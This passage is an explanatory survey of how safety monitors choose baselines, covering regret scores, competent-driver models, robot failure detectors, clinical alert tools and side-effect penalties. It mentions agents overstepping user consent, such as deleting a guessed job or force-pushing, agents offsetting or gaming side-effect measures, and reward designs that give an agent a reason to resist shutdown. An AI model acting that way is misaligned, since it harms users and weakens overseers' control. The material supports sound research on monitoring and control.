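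More recent work has extended the idea to language models. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Cao, Fatemi and others that applies dead-end analysis to the text these models produce. *RealICU* (2026) tests language-model agents on intensive-care records. The agents must list actions likely to help within an hour and "red flags", which are actions to avoid because they could harm the patient in their present condition. Five senior intensive-care physicians did the annotation. Physicians can be wrong too, but they judge the particular action, whereas a record of who died gives only the outcome.

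### Scoring regret after the event

Regret has been more useful for finding mistakes in recordings than for preventing them. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) used it to find when a robot's wrong prediction about people led to a bad decision. Many wrong predictions don't matter. A self-driving car may wrongly expect a distant vehicle to change lanes and still drive well.

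Regret is usually the reward of the best action the robot could have taken minus the reward of the action it took, given what the other drivers actually did. Nakamura and colleagues give two examples in which this works poorly. In one, a car predicts that a stopped truck will move off, starts changing lanes and collides. In the other, a car swerves sharply at a junction to avoid nearby traffic. The swerve has a slightly higher regret (11.7) than the collision (11.4), because the same gap in reward can mean different things in different situations. The formula also requires a reward, and some robots choose their actions without an explicit one.

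They therefore replaced reward with likelihood:

regret = max P(a′ | what the others did) − P(a | what the others did)

Here P is the probability that the robot's own planner would have chosen an action if it had known what the others would do. For a planner with a reward function R, the paper uses P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(a′)), where the sum runs over all candidate actions. The score always lies between 0 and 1. The collision now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

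The formula makes an action whose reward is 11 below the best about 60,000 times less likely than the best, so its probability is practically zero. Its score then depends almost entirely on how clearly the best action stands out from the other candidates. If one good escape route has a probability of 0.9, missing it scores about 0.9. Adding an equally good second route to the list lowers the score for the same mistake to about 0.47. Scores are therefore comparable only if the designers build the candidate lists consistently.

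Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on 96 simulated 20-second driving scenarios. They compared the 20 with the highest regret to the 20 with the largest ordinary prediction error, which is the average distance between the other vehicles' actual and predicted positions. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. Scenarios with large ordinary error tended to have many vehicles or one large but irrelevant prediction mistake. The choice between reward and likelihood mattered much less, with an overlap of 95%.

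They then retrained the predictor on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret. In three difficult held-out scenarios, this reduced the collision cost by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random scenarios reduced it to 7.2, and retraining on all 76 available scenarios reduced it to 1.2. Three test scenarios are very few, but the ordering makes sense.

In a test with a real robot and a pedestrian, the score was 0.31 when a wrong prediction led to a near-collision or contact, and below 0.08 when the prediction was right or the error didn't matter. The robot's planner had no reward function, so the older formula couldn't have been used.

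All of these calculations run after the event, because they need a recording of what the other people did. A live monitor would have to predict what those people will do, using the same kind of predictor whose errors it was supposed to find. Nakamura and colleagues suggest live monitors as future work.

### False alarms from an unreachable ideal

A regret monitor is fair only if the best alternative in its comparison was actually available. A small hospital may have no free intensive-care bed, and a software agent may have no test server for trying a command. If the comparison includes these resources anyway, the monitor will flag people and agents who did the best they could without them.

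The ideal path can also be available but impractical. A delivery robot, for example, is usually safest when it isn't moving, so a regret monitor that ignores delay will flag almost every movement. If the monitor does account for delay, somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid a given risk.

Hindsight causes a subtler error. Imagine that one antibiotic works for 70% of patients with an infection, and another works only for the remaining 30%. Laboratory results take two days, so a doctor who has to treat at once should choose the first. In 30% of cases, the results will show that the second would have been better. An audit that uses those results to measure regret would count these choices as errors, even though the first antibiotic was the best choice before the results arrived. A fair audit compares the doctor's choice with the best one given the information available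 at the time.

Even when every option is real, using the lowest risk estimate as the baseline introduces a bias. Suppose 25 treatments all carry a 10% risk, and the monitor's independent estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 25 estimates will be about 4% on average. A treatment that the monitor correctly scores at 10% then seems to add 6 percentage points of risk, even though no other treatment is safer. The bias grows with the number of options, so a longer list of alternatives can make a regret monitor worse.

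Records of past treatment can also give a misleading picture of the best available path. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined treatment policies learned from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the learned policy recommended anticoagulants far more often than doctors had prescribed them. Anticoagulants made up only 2.5% of all prescriptions, which left few cases to check the recommendation against. A regret monitor that used this policy as the best path would flag many prescriptions on weak evidence.

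### Missed harms from an imagined rescue

Recoverability monitors tend to fail in the other direction. They allow an action because somebody could still prevent the damage, even when nobody will. For example, a monitor may let an agent delete a folder because it has a backup, although the company has never tested restoring one. It may also let a doctor give a risky drug because an antidote exists, although the ward has none in stock.

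An experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows how much recovery depends on whoever has to carry it out. Their guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. They gave the guardrail the correct steering direction at every step, so it only had to put the advice into words. When the driver had no special instructions, 15.1% of runs failed. When they told the driver to follow only advice that sounded particularly urgent, and to do the opposite of any other advice, 46.5% failed. The road and the correct directions were the same in both cases, so a monitor designed for a cooperative driver would have badly overestimated how many runs were recoverable.

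A recoverability monitor also misses any harm that falls short of its failure limit. A robot could use up a 3-metre margin half a metre at a time without triggering a warning, until a small forecast error could cause a crash. Designers can reduce this risk by raising the threshold from zero to some positive margin, but the monitor will then intervene unnecessarily more often.

### Limiting the comparison to real options

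A defender of the best-path baseline can reply that most of these errors come from comparing with the wrong set of options. The best available path should mean the best one this system can carry out with the information and time it has.

For regret, this means choosing the alternatives from a list fixed in advance. Nakamura and colleagues searched a preset list of movements in their robot test. In medicine, the list can depend on patient records. According to *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026), the sepsis benchmark counts a treatment as supported for a given condition only if the records contain more than 20 uses of it. This rule prevents comparison with an ideal based on a handful of patients, but it also excludes good treatments that doctors rarely try.

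For recoverability, the monitor can replace the ideal rescuer with the real one:

Q_b(s, a) = the smallest margin if the installed fallback b takes over after a

Q_b can't be higher than Q, because the fallback, which might be as simple as braking, can't do better than the best possible policy. If an expert driver would leave 2 metres to spare but the installed fallback would hit the wall, Q is positive and Q_b is negative, so a monitor that uses Q_b intervenes. This monitor rejects some actions that a better controller could have recovered from, but unlike a monitor that uses Q, it doesn't depend on a recovery that the installed fallback can't perform.

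The designers still have to check the monitor's forecast of how well the fallback will perform. ReGuard's monitor overestimated its fallback even though Pandya and colleagues trained the two together. The most direct check is to take actions the monitor approves in simulation, hand control to the fallback after each one, and count how often the fallback fails.

Restricting the options can also excuse a badly designed system. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence. Its regret is zero if its only other option is worse, but might be large if alerting the driver is also an option. A live monitor can't add options the system lacks, so somebody has to review the list separately for missing options.

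## Comparing with what people did

A baseline drawn from human behaviour can avoid setting an unreachable standard, because people have already done what it requires. If most drivers stop in time on a particular wet bend, then stopping there is possible. Designers can also build this baseline from records, without working out the best action for every situation.

A monitor can compare an action with what people did in three ways, which often give different results. It can measure how closely the action resembles recorded human actions, compare the action's outcome with the one a typical person would have obtained, or compare it with the one a competent person should have obtained.

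### Resemblance, typical outcomes and competent outcomes

A resemblance score can be as simple as

score = −ln p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the share of people who took action a in situation s. The rarer the action, the higher the score. Nothing in the formula refers to harm.

The two outcome comparisons do measure harm:

added harm = E[L | a, s] − E[L | reference person, s]

L is the loss, such as the number of injuries. For a typical outcome, the reference person is someone picked at random from the population. For a competent outcome, it is someone who meets an agreed standard.

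Suppose that 80% of drivers pass a certain school at 25 mph, 18% at 20 mph and 2% at 10 mph. The road authority considers 20 mph the speed of a careful driver. One monitor flags resemblance scores above 3, and the other two flag any speed that adds more than 2 injuries per 100,000 trips. With invented injury rates, the scores are:

| Proposed speed | Injuries per 100,000 trips | Resemblance score | Added harm against a typical driver | Added harm against a careful driver |
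|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 8 | 0.2 | +0.9 | **+4** |
| 20 mph | 4 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 10 mph | 0.5 | **3.9** | −6.6 | −3.5 |

The scores in bold trigger a flag. Driving at 25 mph is the most dangerous option, but only the comparison with a careful driver flags it. The resemblance monitor flags the safest speed because hardly anyone drives that slowly.

Resemblance is popular partly because its data are easy to collect. It needs only recordings of situations and actions, without harm labels. Estimating a typical outcome requires results from many people in similar situations, or a model of their behaviour and a simulator to run it in. Serious harm is rare, so collecting enough real outcomes can take years. Estimating a competent outcome also requires someone to define competence and measure what a competent person could do, such as how quickly an attentive driver can brake.

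### The careful driver in UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157 includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. The regulation, published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rules, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a highway lane. The models are guidance for approving these systems before sale, not for monitoring them at runtime, but they show how to turn a vague human standard into something a computer can calculate.

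They cover three conflicts: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slower or stationary, or the car ahead suddenly brakes. A simulation puts the modelled driver into each conflict. If that driver avoids a collision, the conflict counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid a collision too.

The first model reacts to a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane.
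2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches 0.774 g, which is hard, after a further 0.6 seconds.

These delays stay the same however fast the other car moves across. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, it has only just reached the lane marking when the model brakes. At 1 metre per second, it is almost 0.7 metres into the next lane by then.

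The second model predicts whether the cars could collide by comparing the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car needs to get completely past. If they could, it calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1 from the distance between the cars and their speeds. The proactive score measures whether the gap is large enough for comfortable braking, and the critical score measures whether a collision is becoming imminent. When only the proactive score is above zero, the model brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 m/s². As the critical score rises from 0 to 1, braking increases from 4 to 6 m/s². The model has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

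### How the models compare with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests whether either model behaves like a careful driver by replaying 38 real near-crashes. All were cut-ins from a US study that put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars.

The researchers reconstructed each car's path from the recordings, then removed one driver's response by holding that car's speed constant from when the driver began braking. The other car always followed its recorded path. Each model then tracked the conflict as it developed and took control when it triggered braking. With no response from the driver or a model, 24 of the 38 conflicts ended in a crash.

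The first model braked in 34 conflicts, later than the real driver in 27 of them. Its median delay was half a second. It crashed three times, always when the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, as expected from the fixed delays. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 conflicts. Across all 38, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier. In five conflicts it was more than 2 seconds early, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

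The comparison is slightly biased against the first model. These were near-crashes, so every driver had by definition avoided a crash, and the sample left out distracted drivers. But only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so excluding them can't have changed much. Olleja and colleagues also think their drivers were about average or somewhat worse, partly because two thirds were under 35. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than most of them.

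As a baseline, the first model would miss harms because it would classify those three conflicts as unpreventable. An automated car that crashed in them could still pass an audit. The second model could produce false alarms. If it slows down at the first slight wobble in the next lane, it may avoid a crash that even a careful person couldn't, and the audit would then count a crash there against the automated car.

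Newer UN rules keep the human standard but leave more of the method open. In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules that require fully automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of one part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to respond, so it was still open to objections in December. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be presumed better. That makes it easier to replace a poor model, but two manufacturers could both claim to meet the standard while measuring different things.

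### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a stricter reference person, a model called NIEON that represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses this model to decide whether new software is ready to drive without anyone at the wheel.

Waymo collects conflicts from human crashes and near-crashes, its own road tests and experts' suggestions. In each one, another road user does something surprising. Waymo runs its software through the conflict, mostly in simulation with recorded or synthetic sensor data, and compares the result with NIEON's. Within each group of similar conflicts, the software has to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding collisions and serious injuries. It can do worse in individual conflicts, partly because the comparison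 unfairly favors NIEON. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps the best result, whereas a person would have to choose one.

According to Kusano and colleagues, nobody drives as well as NIEON, because every driver sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the road user who had to respond to another's surprising move with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. NIEON is therefore a demanding standard that people set for themselves and don't consistently meet, rather than a record of what they do.

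A crash in January 2026 shows what this kind of replay can leave out. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model indicated that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

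Against that baseline, the car's reaction reduced the harm. But "the same situation" includes the car already travelling at 17 mph. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for those surroundings.

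The approach speed could matter as much as the reaction. Braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. In Waymo's estimate for the human driver, that amount is 17² − 14² = 93. If the same driver had been doing 12 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, the impact speed would have been at most √(12² − 93), or about 7 mph, and probably less, because a slower car covers less ground before the driver reacts. This rough calculation doesn't establish that a careful driver would have been doing 12 mph, but it does mean that a monitor comparing only reactions would miss harm caused by approaching too fast.

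Waymo also publishes comparisons of its fleet's crash rates with those of human drivers, and its cars do better. These comparisons cover typical outcomes for a whole fleet, so they are good evidence about whether the cars are safer overall, but they can't show whether one car should have braked earlier on one street. A fleet could have an excellent average and still handle school streets badly, which is why Kusano and colleagues set a separate minimum for each group of conflicts.

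### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots learn tasks by imitating people, often from recordings of someone operating the robot by remote control. These recordings can also serve as the baseline for a failure detector, which stops the robot or calls for help when a task is going wrong.

Real failures are expensive to collect and hard to list in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Shah, Ambrus and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. It scores how unusual the current run is compared with the successes, then uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for raising an alarm. Shah and colleagues found that it detected failures faster and more accurately than the best earlier detectors they tested.

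In a simple version of conformal prediction, the designers set aside 99 successful runs that the detector hasn't learned from and record the highest score in each. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 in 100.

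This limits false alarms without any failure data, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. If a robot drops a glass in a way that looks much like a successful run, the score may never reach the threshold. The 5% limit also stops applying when conditions change, for example if someone moves the robot to a kitchen with different lighting.

A detector that keeps its false-alarm rate within 5% can still stop many jobs unnecessarily. If a robot does 1,000 jobs and would succeed in 950, the detector could interrupt about 48 of those successes. Even if it also caught all 50 failures, almost half its alarms would be false.

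*SAFE* (2025), by contrast, learns from both successes and failures. It is for general-purpose robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models' internal activity differs between runs that are going well and runs that are going badly, and the pattern carries over from one task to another. *SAFE* turns that activity into a score for how likely the task is to fail. It also sets its threshold by conformal prediction. In simulated and real-world tests with several robot models, including on tasks it had not trained on, it had the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning among the detectors compared.

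Training a detector on failures as well as successes should help it handle actions that are unusual but harmless. If every demonstrator picked up a mug by its handle, a detector trained only on successes may flag the robot for safely holding the mug by its body. A detector also trained on failures is more likely to learn that dropping the mug matters more than how the robot grips it. It may still miss a new kind of failure that doesn't resemble any of its training examples.

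Both detectors check for task failure rather than harm. A robot that carries a knife blade-first across a room and puts it in the right drawer has succeeded at the task, and if the demonstrators carried knives that way too, its movement is also normal. To catch this behavior, the designers have to label such runs as failures or use a separate measure of harm.

### Recorded clinicians and guideline care

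A hospital can compare a prescription with what its clinicians usually give or with what guidelines recommend, and the two can differ greatly. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that when Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first added automatic reminders to its records system, adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national level of 40% to over 90%. A resemblance monitor trained on records from before the reminders would have treated much poor care as normal. Overprescribing antibiotics is a common error in Kenyan primary care, so such a monitor might well flag a clinician for correctly withholding them.

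Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses guideline care as its baseline instead. A language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit, along with a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda and examples of good and bad care. It returns green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, or red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

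Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, then rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Because the study compared two groups of clinicians, these figures measure the effect of having the tool, not the accuracy of each alert.

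A separate analysis comes closer to testing the alerts. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare its last colour for each visit with the physicians' ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error:

| Last colour | Error in tests ordered | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29% | 46% | 68% |
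| Yellow | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 31% | 21% | 34% |

Worse colours went with more errors in diagnosis and treatment, but had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests. Even for treatment, physicians found no error in about a third of red visits and an error in about a third of green visits.

Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors by the physicians who rated the visits. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether treatment contained an error scored only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A standard of competent care is hard to audit if competent physicians disagree about it this much. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

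*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same tool, which followed 9,691 patients in 2025. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Better-rated care doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes, so a monitor that scores adherence to guidelines should not report its scores as harm prevented.

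The trial's results are also a reason not to copy clinicians' reactions to alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified only 28% of the time. A monitor trained to predict what clinicians accept would learn to reproduce many choices that the panel did not consider justified.

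Usual practice also changes once a monitor is in use. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. A baseline built from older records would have lagged behind the first group's care. If the monitor keeps learning from new records, its baseline may come to reflect its own influence, including any bad advice that clinicians have adopted.

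### Ordinary commands and authorised ones

A monitor for software agents could learn from logs of engineers' commands or from the actions that users have approved. Approvals contain little information. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a monitor that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time.

Approvals also become less useful as people tire. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users pay more attention to some other decisions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A designer who wants to learn from human judgement might do better with those decisions than with thousands of routine clicks.

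Even perfect records of past work can't show what this user allowed today. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Engineers cancel jobs all the time, so the command would look ordinary. But the agent had guessed which job the user meant, and the job it picked might have belonged to someone else.

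Auto mode's classifier is meant to block such commands. Its instructions distinguish actions the user authorised from those that merely relate to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to make changes.

A user may have requested a rare command, so a classifier's errors depend partly on whether it sees the user's messages. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's commands but not those messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

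Judging what a user has permitted is still hard. In most of the missed harms that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available.

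Authorisation doesn't measure harm either, so it needs its own score. For sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic had a model rate how severe the harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate ratings distinguish an agent that oversteps from a user who knowingly asks for something destructive. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

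### The case for a human standard

The best reason to keep the comparison with people despite these problems, rather than simply minimise predicted harm, is that it provides an attainable standard that somebody can be held to.

Penda had to adjust its standard to make it attainable. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed the clinics' work too drastically, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also stopped the tool from requesting tests that its clinics didn't have. These changes made the alerts usable but let some real gaps in care go unflagged.

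Accountability depends on writing the standard down. Anyone can read the UN models, find the 0.75-second delay and argue that it is too long, and Olleja and colleagues could test the models because the rules and code were public. Comparing with a competent person also fits how people already assign blame, since a doctor's negligence depends on what a competent doctor would have done. A resemblance monitor's standard is much harder to challenge because it is an average of thousands of people's habits, which nobody decided were acceptable.

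Neither argument justifies stopping at human performance when a machine can do better. If an automated car can react in a fifth of a second, comparing it with a driver who needs more than a second will excuse crashes that the car could have avoided. Regulation 157 notes that automated systems may prevent some conflicts that it classifies as unpreventable for people. Designers can treat a competent person's performance as the minimum and look for further improvements by comparing the system's choice with the best path it can carry out.

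Resemblance is more useful for deciding what to examine than what to block. An unusual action is a good reason to run a slower forecast or ask a person, because the monitor's predictions are likely to be less reliable for such actions. In the school example, this extra check would clear the car doing 10 mph. It would never run for the car doing 25, because that speed is common, so the monitor needs the careful-driver comparison for common actions as well.

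## Choosing when the baseline branches off

A software agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a patient may get a new prescription every few days. To judge one step in such a sequence, a monitor needs a branch point, the moment when its imagined alternative departs from what really happened. The alternative can begin at the start of the task, just before the latest action or at a checkpoint in between. Designers face this choice with every baseline:

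| Baseline | Branching at the start | Branching before the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | The agent never acts | The agent does nothing from now on |
| Default continuation | The original plan runs its course | The present plan runs its course |
| Best path | The best course available at the start | The best course still available |
| Human demonstration | A competent person does the whole task | A competent person takes over now |

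Suppose a doctor has given a patient the wrong antibiotic for three days and now proposes a stronger, riskier drug. A competent doctor who had treated the patient from the start wouldn't need the riskier drug, so a baseline that branches off at the start shows the harm of the three lost days. But a competent doctor who took over today might prescribe it at once, so a baseline that branches off today shows that the prescription is reasonable.

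### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers have studied this choice most closely in work on side effects, which are unwanted changes that an AI agent causes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents to avoid them by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

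total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how much the two states of the world differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One version of d, relative reachability, takes every possible state and averages how much harder it has become to reach. The researchers tried three baselines, each of which supplies a state to compare with the actual one at time t:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
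- The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be at time t if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Everything it did before that stays the same.

The starting-state baseline treats every change as the agent's doing. This can lead to interference, where the agent resists changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the penalty pushes the agent to take the dish off the belt.

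Both inaction baselines solve this problem, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. But the initial-inaction baseline can lead the agent to undo the intended result, which is called offsetting. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt to break.

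With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty stops. The table shows how agents behaved with one common version of relative reachability:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Initial inaction | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

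The choice of d matters too. Offsetting disappeared in versions that penalised only irreversible losses, because taking the vase off the belt then carried no penalty. The worlds were also tiny grids, and the researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which real monitors have to estimate.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline works well only if doing nothing is acceptable at every moment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that it often isn't. If the software driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had raised a similar problem in 2018. If the default at every point on a winding road is a crash, the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

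An earlier branch point doesn't necessarily help. If the software takes over from a human driver while the car is moving at speed, inaction from the start is just as dangerous. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, much like a safe fallback, but they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

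Some offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door, which undoes part of what it has just done.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Even if the penalty includes a forecast of delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase once, when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no penalty. Under the initial-inaction baseline, the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so closing the door avoids a penalty. For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends branching at the start, although the 2018 paper had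 favoured the stepwise baseline.

That brings back the problem of the agent returning the rescued vase to the belt. The 2020 paper proposes giving the task reward for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for moving it. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows an agent to close the door but not to put the vase back.

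When the baseline should branch off is still an open question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on training considerate agents, uses the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and never penalises doing nothing. In a monitor, never penalising inaction is also a weakness, because an agent that leaves the door open is doing nothing and so isn't penalised.

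### What carries over to a monitor

Interference and offsetting are incentives that arise when training adjusts an agent's behaviour to reduce a penalty. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't train anything, so it doesn't create them. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) rely on this difference in *SafeLife 1.0*, their benchmark for side effects. They grade trained agents against an initial-inaction baseline, but they warn developers not to train with the same measure, because agents would then learn to pass the test instead of learning to avoid side effects in general.

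The faulty comparisons also cause wrong verdicts in monitors. Suppose a colleague deletes some old files while an agent is working. A monitor with a starting-state baseline raises a false alarm because it counts the missing files against the agent. With an initial-inaction baseline, a monitor that scores every difference would flag the rescued vase, but one that uses the harm formula wouldn't, because the formula counts only changes for the worse. When inaction is unsafe, both training and monitoring miss harms. For example, a monitor whose baseline is a crash will pass almost anything milder.

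The incentives can also return when the monitor affects what the agent does. A monitor that replaces flagged actions with the lowest-scoring option is also reducing a penalty. With a starting-state baseline, it might restore the files that the colleague meant to delete. An agent that revises its plan until the monitor accepts it may end up offsetting for the same reason. If developers then train the agent on the monitor's outputs, the original training problem fully returns.

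### Ten small deletions

Suppose an agent that is freeing up disk space proposes ten deletions. Each adds one percentage point to the risk that the company loses data it needs, and the alarm sounds when the harm score exceeds five points. The branch point determines whether it ever does:

| Branch point | Highest score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before each deletion | 1 point | Never |
| Start of the task | 10 points | Sixth deletion |
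| A new checkpoint after every four deletions | 4 points | Never |
| A single checkpoint after the second deletion | 8 points | Eighth deletion |

The same weakness let a doctor raise a dose ten times without triggering a flag. If each step adds r points and the monitor renews its baseline every k steps, the score never exceeds k × r. More frequent checkpoints therefore make slow accumulation harder to detect. A sensible checkpoint follows an event that justifies accepting the risk so far, such as a person reviewing the deletions. The agent shouldn't be able to create a checkpoint itself, for example by starting a new session.

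A baseline fixed at the start also has drawbacks. Suppose the user sees the alarm and lets the agent continue. The total stays above five points, so the monitor would flag every later action, even reading a file. It can avoid this by flagging an action only if the total is too high and the action itself adds risk. The alarm also doesn't mean that the sixth deletion was worse than the first, and blocking the sixth leaves five points of added risk in place.

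A baseline that branches off early is also harder to estimate, because the world has had longer to change for other reasons. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The fair comparison is with what that person would have done on this occasion, not with an average of both possibilities, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make that comparison outside a simulator. SafeLife's patterns grow and die unpredictably even when the agent does nothing, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare the result with 1,000 states, rather than one, from a run without the agent.

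Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that undoing a recent change is usually harmless, but that people may have come to rely on an old one. They suggest that a fixed-length window might be a reasonable compromise. For the deletions, the window would have to cover at least six steps.

A predictor can also score the agent's whole situation without subtracting a baseline. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks what data an agent has seen, what tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible, then uses these to calculate the probability of an eventual safety violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. This method catches risk that accumulates over several steps, but because the score measures absolute risk, it can't separate the risk the agent added from the risk that was already there.

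### Why step scores may not add up

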